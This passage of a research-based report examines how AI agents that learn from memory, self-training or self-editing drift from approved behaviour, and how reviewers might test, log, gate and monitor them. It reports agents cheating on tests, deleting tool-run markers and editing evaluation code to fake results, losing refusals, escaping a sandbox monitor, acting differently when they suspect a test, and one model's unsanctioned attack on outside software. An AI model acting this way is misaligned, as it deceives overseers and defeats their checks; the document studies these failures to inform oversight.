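An agent can also become less dependable without breaking any rule. A personal assistant that forgets a user's nut allergy may order a dangerous dinner without violating any instruction it can still see. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark for this kind of decline. It measures accuracy and does not count safety violations.

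The main tests run for 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, in six settings such as household planning and software projects. Along the way, facts appear and change, and some are easily confused with similar ones. At ten checkpoints the agent answers questions from its memory, and fixed rules score the answers instead of an AI judge. The benchmark distinguishes four kinds of ageing. In compression failures, the agent loses facts when it rewrites its memory. In interference failures, similar facts make a stored fact harder to retrieve. In revision failures, the agent gives an old value after a newer one has replaced it. Maintenance failures follow an event such as a change of model.

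The results below cover four of the ten memory systems, all run with GPT-6 Luna, the stronger of the two OpenAI models in the main comparison.

| Memory system | Facts gone from memory by session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value | Extra facts lost after a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
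| Notes the agent manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Summary that the agent keeps consolidating | 97% | 17 points | 4% | None |
| MemoryOS, a layered store | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0% |

No system was best on every measure. A memory that stores everything tends to return outdated values, and one that continually rewrites itself stays current but drops facts that never changed. Whoever approves an agent therefore needs to know which failure would matter more in its job.

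In the consolidating system, a routine upgrade from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 at session 30 led to the loss of a further 64 per cent of the stored facts, compared with leaving the old model in place. A developer who tested the new model only on fresh agents would not have seen this loss. Users might also miss it, because when Zhu and colleagues asked agents for work that depended on a remembered fact, such as an email to the user's gym, most of the failed replies still looked complete.

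Short tests can favour a design that later falls behind others. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a memory with a fixed size limit performed best over a short history. By nine weeks, its accuracy on questions about early events had fallen from 96.3 to 72.2 per cent, and other designs had overtaken it.

A memory can also be accurate when the agent stores it and become false later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents use simple online services, then changed a detail without announcing it. In one case, a calendar service renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". An agent with no experience of the service read the current definition and correctly used "guests". An agent that had used the old version wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the request but stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that the event was scheduled.

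In a harder version, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, so an agent could learn that priorities ran from 1 to 4 but not which number meant the highest priority. Agents without experience succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks, those with up-to-date experience in 100 per cent, and those with outdated experience in 23 per cent.

Learning helps a system keep up with changing surroundings only if the system notices the change, and in these results experienced agents checked the documentation much less often. *When Memory Lies* (2026) found harsher consequences in a simulated world with deadly hazards. GPT-4o died in 74.4 per cent of trials when it trusted an outdated memory and in 28.0 per cent when it discarded the memory. Explicitly checking the memory before using it removed most of the extra harm.

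### Agents that memory left unchanged or made safer

Some agents barely changed. In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents first repaired out-of-date software tests, which was the right thing to do, and then worked on programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. Notes from the repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29 per cent to 74 per cent, but the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18 per cent to 19 per cent.

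The evidence does not show that better models solve the problem. In another test, after writing notes about users who wanted tougher criticism, Fable 5 reported flaws in 54 per cent of sound arguments, compared with at most 4 per cent without the notes. Newer Sonnet and Opus models cheated more after gaining experience than older ones did. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models wrongly apply stored facts about a user to unrelated questions, found that larger models did not reliably do better.

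The form of the memory also mattered. Liang and colleagues tested whether agents would rewrite a correct test to hide a broken safeguard, such as a faulty permission check. Sonnet 5 did so in 82 per cent of trials when given its own notes on earlier work, 0.8 per cent when given raw transcripts of the same work, and 3.2 per cent with no memory.

Experience can make agents safer if it includes reliable information about safety. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through 1,024 tasks and, after each one, gave it the benchmark's assessment of whether it had acted safely. Software turned these assessments into stored lessons, instructions and permission rules for later tasks. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 18.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 28.4 per cent for the same system without this learning, and the agent also completed many more tasks. The improvement cannot be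 attributed to memory alone, because the instructions and permissions also changed.

An office agent is seldom told whether its work was safe, because customers rate their satisfaction instead. A company could have staff label a sample of the work as safe or unsafe, at some cost. Even this has a side effect, since Zhao and colleagues found that storing an agent's refusals of harmful requests limited the decline in safety but also made the agent refuse harmless requests.

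### How often this happens outside the laboratory

None of these experiments measures how often memory causes harm in real use. To make the effect large enough to study, Al-Tawaha and colleagues took most of their probes from ordinary messages on which at least one memory design had already failed in a trial run. They warn against treating the resulting rates as estimates for deployed agents. The rates also rose on randomly chosen messages, but from a lower level.

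The published experiments do not show what share of everyday requests resemble the probes, and the expected number of violations depends on that share. Suppose an office agent handles 25,000 requests a year, and memory causes a violation in 20 per cent of the risky ones. The company can expect 50 violations a year if 1 request in 100 is risky, but only one every two years if 1 in 10,000 is.

The results are also uncertain because the users and companies were simulated and developers have since replaced most of the models. A few studies come closer to real products. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) planted preferences for insecure programming habits in the memories of ChatGPT and Gemini. The share of vulnerable code rose by 11.0 to 15.3 percentage points, compared with 7.0 to 8.3 when a user typed the same preferences into the request. The difference suggests that a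 tester who pastes old notes into a prompt will underestimate the effect those notes have when stored in memory. The study did not measure how often users create such memories by accident.

The experiments provide almost no direct evidence about weapons. All of them tested either language models that read text from a memory store or simulated agents built on such models. A weapon that learned to recognise lorries under camouflage netting would do so by changing its parameters, so rates measured on an office assistant cannot predict how quickly the weapon's errors would grow.

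## Do limits set in advance hold when a system rewrites itself?

Approving a range of change in advance works only if the system stays within that range. A system can leave the range through many small changes that are each permitted, or by altering the limits if its own code or parameters contain them. The evidence on both problems comes from simulated medical software and from AI agents, so it applies to weapons only by analogy.

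### How small permitted changes add up

As in the patient-monitor example, ten updates that may each be 2 points worse than the last can cost a system 20 points without breaking the rule. How far it can fall depends on which version the rule uses for comparison. Let a₀ be the original accuracy, aₖ the accuracy after k updates, and ε the permitted loss. The guaranteed minimum is then:

- compared with the last version: aₖ ≥ a₀ − kε
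- compared with the original: aₖ ≥ a₀ − ε
- compared with every earlier version: aₖ ≥ max(a₀, …, aₖ₋₁) − ε

Suppose the original system is 90 per cent accurate and the permitted loss is 2 percentage points. If a later version reaches 96 per cent, the minimum for the next version rises to 94 per cent when it is compared with every earlier version. If it is compared only with the original, the minimum stays at 88 per cent.

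A rule that allowed no loss would block useful tradeoffs, such as accepting a few more false alarms for a large gain in detecting illness. But allowing some loss carries a risk that drug researchers have long known about and call bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in software that sorts patients into ill and healthy. They tracked the share of ill patients the software detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Under most of the policies they compared, a new version was approved if a statistical test showed that it was better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

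In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, swapping the measures each time. Each proposal satisfies the rule, but approving two in a row lowers both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. An approval counted as bad if the new version broke the rule when compared with any previously approved version.

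The table gives averages over 50 runs. "Accuracy" stands for both measures, which were almost equal. The last column gives the highest average count in any window of 15 rounds.

| Approval policy | Final accuracy after steady decline (start: 79%) | Final accuracy after rise and fluctuation (start: 70%) | Bad approvals during rise and fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 79% | 70% | 0 |
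| Compare with the last approved version | 72% | 80% | 0.02 |
| Compare with the original | 78% | 75% | 6.3 |
| Compare with every approved version | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71% | 15 |

Comparing each new version with the original stopped the steady decline in one simulation but did badly in the other, where the original was poor. Once the software had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still beat the original, so the policy approved versions that lost the improvement. Only comparing each new version with every approved version worked in both simulations.

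A test that wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad versions will eventually pass one if the manufacturer keeps proposing them. Feng and colleagues therefore made all the tests in each window of 15 rounds share one error budget.

The strict policy approves good changes more slowly. When every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, accuracy over the run averaged 75 per cent under the strict policy and 77 per cent under the policy of comparing each proposal with the last version. The strict policy lost more accuracy when the patient population changed in ways that meant the better of two versions could later become the worse one. It ended at 63 per cent, while the original version would have ended at 77 per cent if left unchanged.

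The researchers designed the declining proposals to provoke errors, so the results show what each rule permits, not how often real software declines. They conclude that a fully automatic policy cannot both control errors indefinitely and approve good changes quickly. They suggest that experts might review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy, which would combine an approved range with renewed approval.

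### Safety that nobody measures during learning

A limit on lost accuracy protects accuracy and nothing else, so an agent's safety can decline unnoticed while its scores improve.

Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe when trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks and learns from solving them. They ran it for 200 steps on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested each version every ten steps on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses drifted downwards over the run. Every self-trained model they examined, including one with 70 billion parameters, ended less safe than it began. Safety declined even when the training data a model generated for itself contained nothing explicitly harmful.

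A similar loss occurred in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising the steps at which it recently failed. Before this training, the agent refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites.

In both systems, the refusals depended on parameters that training was changing, and no training step checked whether the system still refused. The approved range for the office agent included a rule that refusals "may become stricter but not weaker". An agent that trained itself in this way would break that rule, and nothing would stop it until somebody reran the tests.

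Tools that an agent makes for itself can carry a weakness from one task to the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an ordinary archive file, and the agent could write a tool to do it. The archive in the second task might contain a file path that would overwrite part of the operating system. Across eight leading models of 2024 and 2025, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives the figure as over 76 per cent, but in the detailed results only GPT-4o reached 76. Some of the tools were vulnerable. In other cases the tool was sound, but the agent left out a safety check when using it. The figures do not show how many of these failures would have happened if the agents had not reused tools.

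A tool can also become unsafe simply because it is used for a new task. One agent wrote a program that removed names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer records. The agent later used the same program on medical records, but the program left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. An approval that allowed "small programs that read and reformat files" would have covered both uses.

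The result of the workflow experiment is the hardest of these for a reviewer to anticipate. The AFlow framework improved the workflow of a Qwen2.5-72B agent over 20 rounds, using ordinary programming tasks. Beforehand, the agent refused 58 of 160 requests to write malicious programs. Afterwards it refused 9, and the number it fulfilled rose from 87 to 133.

The new workflow produced three answers and chose one, which looked harmless, but the selection step favoured detailed answers. For one malicious request, it chose a program that actually communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed text pretending to. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) illustrates the general problem with a coding agent whose evaluator may accept an unsafe repair because it rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations.

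### The agent that deleted the markers

In the experiments above, learning damaged safety as a side effect. An agent that edits its own code can also remove a check directly, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

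Their system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model whose parameters never change. In each round, software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The changed agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a later change may build on it.

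After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a selection of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The first agent had solved 20 per cent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

The agents could not change the language model, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parent agents and keeping the archive. They also ran in a sandbox, isolated from the host computer. The researchers reported no harmful behaviour in the generated agents, but a side experiment produced a clear case of cheating.

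The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. To measure progress, they had the agent's software add special markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran. If the model's own text contained those markers, the check counted it as fabricated tool output.

One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. With no markers to imitate, the model could keep inventing results without the check detecting them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing invented tool results from the output.

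The researchers hid the checking code from the agents while the agents modified themselves, and reported that cheating was more frequent when the code was not hidden. Agents could still defeat the check by deleting the markers it depended on. A limit holds only if the system can change neither the rule nor the evidence used to enforce it.

The office agent's refund limit could fail in the same way. The agent cannot alter the payment system, but if it can edit the customer's form, it can tick the refund box itself. A weapon's monitor has a similar weakness if it gets the weapon's position from the component that learns. The monitor should have its own positioning receiver, because otherwise an error in what the weapon has learned could make the monitor enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

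### Successors that can change more of themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine could improve its coding, but people had written the procedure for choosing what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. Its agents learned to predict which research papers conferences had accepted, reaching 71 per cent accuracy on new papers. The first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

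The agents also became better at improving other agents. After practising on paper review and robotics, they spent 50 rounds building graders for mathematical solutions. The best graders reached a median accuracy of 63 per cent, compared with zero for those built by the original improvement procedure. In the process, the agents had written tools to track their own performance and a memory of what had worked.

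Approval of a system that rewrites itself has to cover both its future changes and the procedure that produces them. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a guarantee for one version of that procedure must be rechecked for the next, because the new version may relax the conditions for accepting a change.

In the main Hyperagents experiments, people still fixed how the system scored agents and chose the parents of new agents. The researchers say this makes the system safer and more stable but limits how fully it can modify itself. They have begun to let the system change how it chooses parents. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) explores letting coding agents inspect their own modifications and decide which to keep without any outside task score. This would remove one of the few checks outside the agents.

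Most of these systems improve themselves in a separate run, so people can examine the result before using it. But *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as changing its own code, especially its tools, while it works on a task, which leaves no time for people to examine the changes before they are used.

Even a fixed outer score does not prevent an agent from changing its code to misreport results. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined the published code changes of several systems for edits that made results appear better than they were or broke some other condition, such as keeping complete records or staying within permissions. In their illustration, two lines hidden in a longer edit replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it. Their definition of tampering does not require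 intent to deceive.

An AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged at least one such edit in 63.1 per cent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6 per cent of Hyperagents' rounds. The final best agents still contained an average of 3.5 such edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents. Some of these edits dated from the first ten rounds and remained at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds.

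These rates are uncertain. When Wang and colleagues planted edits in real code changes, the auditor found 75 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless edits made to look similar. At that rate, a round with ten such lookalikes would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits probably look less suspicious, so false alarms may be rarer in practice.

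In Hyperagents, 59 per cent of the reported edits affected evaluation. Many of these edits probably changed code the agents used to assess themselves, since the agents could not access the scoring that decided which of them became parents. External scoring can stop an agent from raising its own score, but it leaves in place misleading code that does not lower the agent's task performance.

The strongest evidence in favour of outer limits comes from AIDE², a system that improves an agent for AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the agent one score to guide its work on each task and used a second score, hidden from the agent, to decide whether to keep each change to its code. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. On four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, the final version matched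 or beat an agent that the researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed over two years.

The researchers also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its visible score without doing the job better. On a type of task not used for selection, the rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent during the run, compared with 39 per cent for the agent that people had developed. Nobody had selected for less reward hacking, but it probably fell because agents that exploited the visible score did worse on the hidden one. The remaining rate is still far too high for an agent that handles payments, and the result comes from one main run.

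### Repairing lost safety

Developers can also let an agent learn and then try to restore its safety. Shao and colleagues tried this for several kinds of change, with mixed results. After self-training, one Absolute-Zero model responded safely in 59.5 per cent of tests. A short round of safety training raised this to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

A safety instruction for the workflow's selection step raised refusals of malicious requests from 9 to 21 out of 160, far short of the original 58. An instruction worked much better against malicious code from outside. The researchers hid such code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. Telling Qwen3-235B to assess the projects' safety raised its refusal rate from 7.3 to 69 per cent, which still left nearly a third accepted.

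These repairs restore safety in the parts of the system that learning can change, so a model that resumes self-training may lose its refusals again. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether repairs last once an agent resumes learning.

### Checking each change before it takes effect

A gate tests every proposed change and blocks any that fail. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gates in small programs that language models repeatedly edited to make them cheaper to run. Each program had to check whether an action was permitted before carrying it out.

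Checking for permission every time is slow, so one edited program stored the result and checked again only when the permission's version number changed. It passed all the tests and ran more efficiently. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw a permission without changing its version number. The edited program kept acting on withdrawn permissions, while the original, which checked every time, remained correct. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited under full testing, 22 became unsafe when the rules changed in this way.

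The gate then failed if it used old test results. In another experiment with 48 editing histories, systems that chose programs by their stored scores kept 22 unsafe ones in use, although a correct alternative was available in every case. When the researchers updated the scores under the new rules and let editing continue, all 48 histories ended with programs that passed the original tests. Three of those programs proved unsafe in a separate set of tests that combined events in new ways.

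A gate also needs a rule for when every candidate fails. Many systems keep the current program. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements were unsafe, so rejecting the replacements left an unsafe program running. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14.

Models also repaired programs more successfully when they edited the original instead of the failed code. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed code, compared with one when models edited the original. The advantage varied between models, and stronger ones repaired most programs either way.

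Strict gates still allowed useful improvement. In the main experiment, when each round's chosen program had to pass the full tests before going into use, the final programs were fully correct and cost on average over 43 per cent less to run than the originals. That saving excludes the cost of testing, so a program used only briefly could cost more to check than it saves. The experiments also assumed that people had written the rules correctly and that the editing model could not change the tests.

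If a rule change makes even the original version unsafe, the program has no safe version to return to. Zhang and colleagues paused the program in this case until a version passed. An office agent can usually stop for an hour, but pausing an air-defence gun leaves its crew unprotected.

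## Can a harmful change be noticed in time?

Renewed approval protects people only if reviewers find a harmful change before it has done much damage. For rare failures, the first obstacle is the number of tests reviewers would need to run.

### How many tests it takes

Let a trial be one situation, drawn at random from those the system will meet in use, and let p be the chance that the system fails it. If the trials are independent and the system stays the same throughout, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, a reviewer needs enough trials that a system failing exactly that often would get through them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

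0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, n is roughly 3/p. That gives 3,000 trials here and 30,000 civilian vehicles for the earlier limit of 1 in 10,000.

The system has to pass all of these trials. If it fails once, the reviewer would need about 4,700 trials in total to make the same claim. Even a system that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 3,000. The trials must also be independent, so 60 runs of the same 50 requests would not count as 3,000.

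An army with 500 weapons that have each learned from their own experience has 500 different systems to test. If test results for one weapon don't apply to another, the army needs 3,000 trials for each, or 1.5 million in total, and must repeat them at the next review. These trials give 95 per cent confidence only for each weapon individually. To be 95 per cent confident that all 500 meet the limit, reviewers could reduce the permitted chance of wrongly passing each weapon from 5 per cent to 0.01 per cent, which requires about 9,200 trials per weapon, or 4.6 million in total.

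A computer can run 1.5 million stored images through a target recogniser with fairly little human work. Office agents take more work to test because someone has to judge what they write. At one minute per reply, judging 1.5 million replies would take 25,000 hours.

### When reviewers can pool results

If all 500 weapons run the same frozen version, such as one trained on their pooled recordings, six trials on each are enough because all 3,000 trials test the same system.

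When weapons have learned separately, testing each one six times reveals only their average failure rate. If 499 of 500 weapons never fail and the last fails a quarter of the time, the average failure rate is 1 in 2,000, comfortably within the limit, yet the bad weapon has an 18 per cent chance of passing its six trials. The average may be good enough for planning how many mistakes to expect across the army, but a commander needs to know whether the particular weapon being activated is the bad one.

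Reviewers can also pool results for any part that the units share and cannot change. If the same payment software enforces the refund limit for every customer's agent, one thorough test of the limit covers them all. Pooling agents with similar memories is harder to justify. The shuffling experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer some support, since the content of a memory mattered more than the order in which the agent stored it. Somebody would still have to show that the memories are similar in the ways that affect safety.

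Large changes take far fewer trials to find. If a system has begun to fail in one trial out of ten, 29 trials have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one failure. Several of the changes in the memory and self-training experiments were at least this large, so a modest monthly test could have revealed them, though it could not have shown that a dangerous failure was rarer than 1 in 1,000.

### Snapshots, probes, logs and rollback

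Four ordinary engineering tools make repeated testing practical.

| Tool | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Saved snapshot | The exact state of the system on a given day, for testing and comparison | Anything outside the system, such as a website that has changed |
| Fixed probe set | Evidence of change in the behaviours it covers | Behaviours that no probe covers |
| Change log | When a note, tool or parameter changed, and after what experience | Whether the change is harmful |
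| Return to an earlier state | Removal of everything learned since then | Damage already done |

A snapshot has to include everything that learning can alter. For an agent, this means its notes, tools and workflow as well as its model. Testers should run probes on a read-only copy, as Al-Tawaha et al. and Zhu et al. did.

Snapshots can also help locate a fault. Zhu and colleagues ask an agent the same question under three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its memory as usual. In the second, a perfect search finds the relevant records in its memory. In the third, it receives the relevant passages from the original conversations. For example, a personal assistant might forget a user's nut allergy. If it answers correctly in the second condition, the fact is still in its memory and the search is at fault. If it succeeds only in the third, it failed to store the fact properly or later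 lost it. If it fails in all three, the model is misusing information it has. Restoring an earlier snapshot might recover a lost allergy note, but it would not fix a model that misreads the note.

Using the same probes on two versions of an agent makes the results comparable, but repeating those probes does not test anything new. If a harmful change affects 1 request in 100, a random set of 50 probes has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one affected request. If the set includes none in January, it will still include none in June. Drawing 50 fresh requests each month would raise the chance to 95 per cent after six months, but the agent would have been causing harm in the meantime.

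A change log is most useful once someone suspects a problem. In Shao and colleagues' refund simulation, the log helped explain the agent's decline afterwards, but the same entry would have looked harmless beforehand. The log also has to be kept where the agent cannot edit it. OpenAI has reported that its agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AI monitoring.

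People have to find a safe version of the agent before they can restore it. With 30 daily snapshots, they can test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the start of the problem, and repeat. Five tests are enough if the problem persisted once it began and every test result is correct. The restored agent will lack anything useful it learned after that snapshot, and it may learn the same bad habit again if customers keep rewarding it.

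### An alarm before the agent answers

All of these tools work best between tasks. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that works during a task, after the agent has searched its memory but before it replies. Memory can cause a violation only by putting unsuitable material in the model's input, so the monitor can check the input for that material.

The monitor first extracts the people, organisations and other details mentioned in the request and in each retrieved record, then measures where they match and conflict. For example, when a question from one diabetic patient retrieves notes about another, the illness matches but the person does not. The monitor combines these results with information about the search, such as each record's age and similarity to the request, to predict whether the reply will contain a violation. If it predicts one, the software can remove the suspect records,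 have the agent answer without memory, or send the case for verification.

The researchers tested the monitor on people and conversations that it had not seen in training. Its recall, the share of violations for which it raised an alarm, was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the university registrar. This was the highest recall of the monitors they compared, including some built around American privacy rules for health and education records. Its F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, were much lower, at 0.692 and 0.573. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and it follows from the other two figures:

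precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1)

The result is about 0.54 for the medical practice and 0.40 for the registrar. These values are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs. So roughly half the alarms for the medical practice and three-fifths for the registrar were false.

False alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary use, where violations are rarer than among the researchers' deliberately risky probes. The table shows the monitor's expected results on 10,000 requests. In the first two rows, a fifth of the requests would lead to violations, close to the share in the sample of replies that people checked. In the last two rows, 1 in 100 would. The calculation assumes the monitor raises false alarms on the same proportion of safe requests in both cases.

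| Setting | Violations without the monitor | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practice, risky requests | 2,000 | 1,940 | 60 | about 1,670 | 54% |
| Registrar, risky requests | 2,000 | 1,968 | 32 | about 2,900 | 40% |
| Medical practice, ordinary requests | 100 | 97 | 3 | about 2,060 | 4% |
| Registrar, ordinary requests | 100 | 98 | 2 | about 3,590 | 3% |

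Everyday requests are probably easier to recognize as safe than the risky probes, so the false alarm figures in the last two rows may be too high. Whether false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the agent answers without memory, about a fifth of the medical practice's replies become less personal, which may be acceptable for preventing 97 of 100 violations. If a staff member instead spends two minutes checking each alarm, the checks take about 72 hours for every 10,000 requests, and after hundreds of false alarms that person may start approving replies without reading them.

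The errors of the AI judge that labelled the violations also affect the monitor. People who checked a sample agreed with 62 per cent of the memory-induced violations the judge found for the medical practice and 29 per cent for the registrar. If that sample is representative, only about 33 per cent of the monitor's alarms on risky medical requests, and 12 per cent on risky registrar requests, would be for violations that a person would recognise. The monitor would still have caught about 95 per cent of the real violations in both settings, even if every violation it missed was real.

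The researchers did not report testing this monitor on the coding agents that leaked passwords. Those agents followed notes they had written for the same job, so a search for mismatched people and topics might have found nothing odd. None of the agents flagged its own unsafe act. A company could plant false passwords as the researchers did, which would give a reliable alarm for those passwords but not for anything else.

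A weapon that learns by changing its parameters has no retrieved records to inspect. The nearest equivalent is to compare its current recogniser with the approved one before each strike instead of at the next review.

### When the damage comes first

Any check that follows the act lets some harm through. If a harmful change begins at a random moment and reviews take place every T days, the next review is on average T/2 days away. With r days to judge the results and stop the behaviour, and h harmful acts a day, the total is:

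expected harmful acts = h × (T/2 + r)

An agent that starts making ten false delivery promises a day will make 180 on average before people stop it, if they review it every 30 days and take three days to respond. Weekly reviews reduce the average to 65 and daily reviews to 35. More frequent reviews can't reduce it below 30, because the agent makes that many during the three-day response. These figures assume that the first review after the change detects it.

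The company can apologise to 180 customers, but a weapon with permission for four strikes may make all four within minutes, and no review schedule would help the people it hit. If an act cannot be reversed, the alarm has to come before it, or a fixed limit has to keep the damage small.

In July 2026, models took unsanctioned actions against real people during cybersecurity evaluations run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models (AISI, 2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that an outsider maintained. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, and has since tightened its security and monitoring. It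 had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases were off. Neither account suggests that the model had changed through learning in use. The incident is relevant here because the actions reached outsiders before anyone stopped them, even though the purpose of the exercise was to observe the model.

Monitors that watch an agent's actions as it works could respond faster. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties such monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one experiment, described by 凤凰网, researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64 per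 cent of runs. When it tried, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The experiment measured what models can do on request, not how often they would do it unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

### Models that suspect a test

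A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is in a test. 凤凰网 reported in December 2026 that, in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. This does not show that the model concluded it was in a test or acted differently as a result. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which come from other companies, can tell when someone is evaluating them.

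Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that tempted it to do so, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

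In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they compared doing worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. A model may therefore look unsafe because it has misidentified what the test measures.

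Anthropic's audits linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimated how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

An agent that behaves differently in tests undermines the sample-size calculation, which assumes that trials resemble real use. If a model cheats in 7 per cent of tests and 34 per cent of real tasks, running more tests only makes the estimate of the 7 per cent more precise. Comparing each version with the last removes the error if it stays constant, but it may change. For example, suppose an agent fails 10 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test and 2 per cent when it does, and it suspects half of the tests. Reviewers will measure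 a failure rate of 6 per cent. Six months later, the agent fails 14 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test, but it now suspects 80 per cent of them. Reviewers will measure 4.4 per cent and conclude that it has become safer.

Agents built on language models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A simple target recogniser cannot tell that it is being tested, although stored images may still differ from what it sees in battle. Reviewers can record how often an agent's model mentions a test and treat good results with more caution if it does so more often than before. They can also build probes from real requests, or compare test results with samples of actual work. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its tests and real use in this way. Samples of real work avoid most of the distortion, but they reveal a harmful act only after the agent has committed it.

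## Does the earlier decision still make someone responsible?

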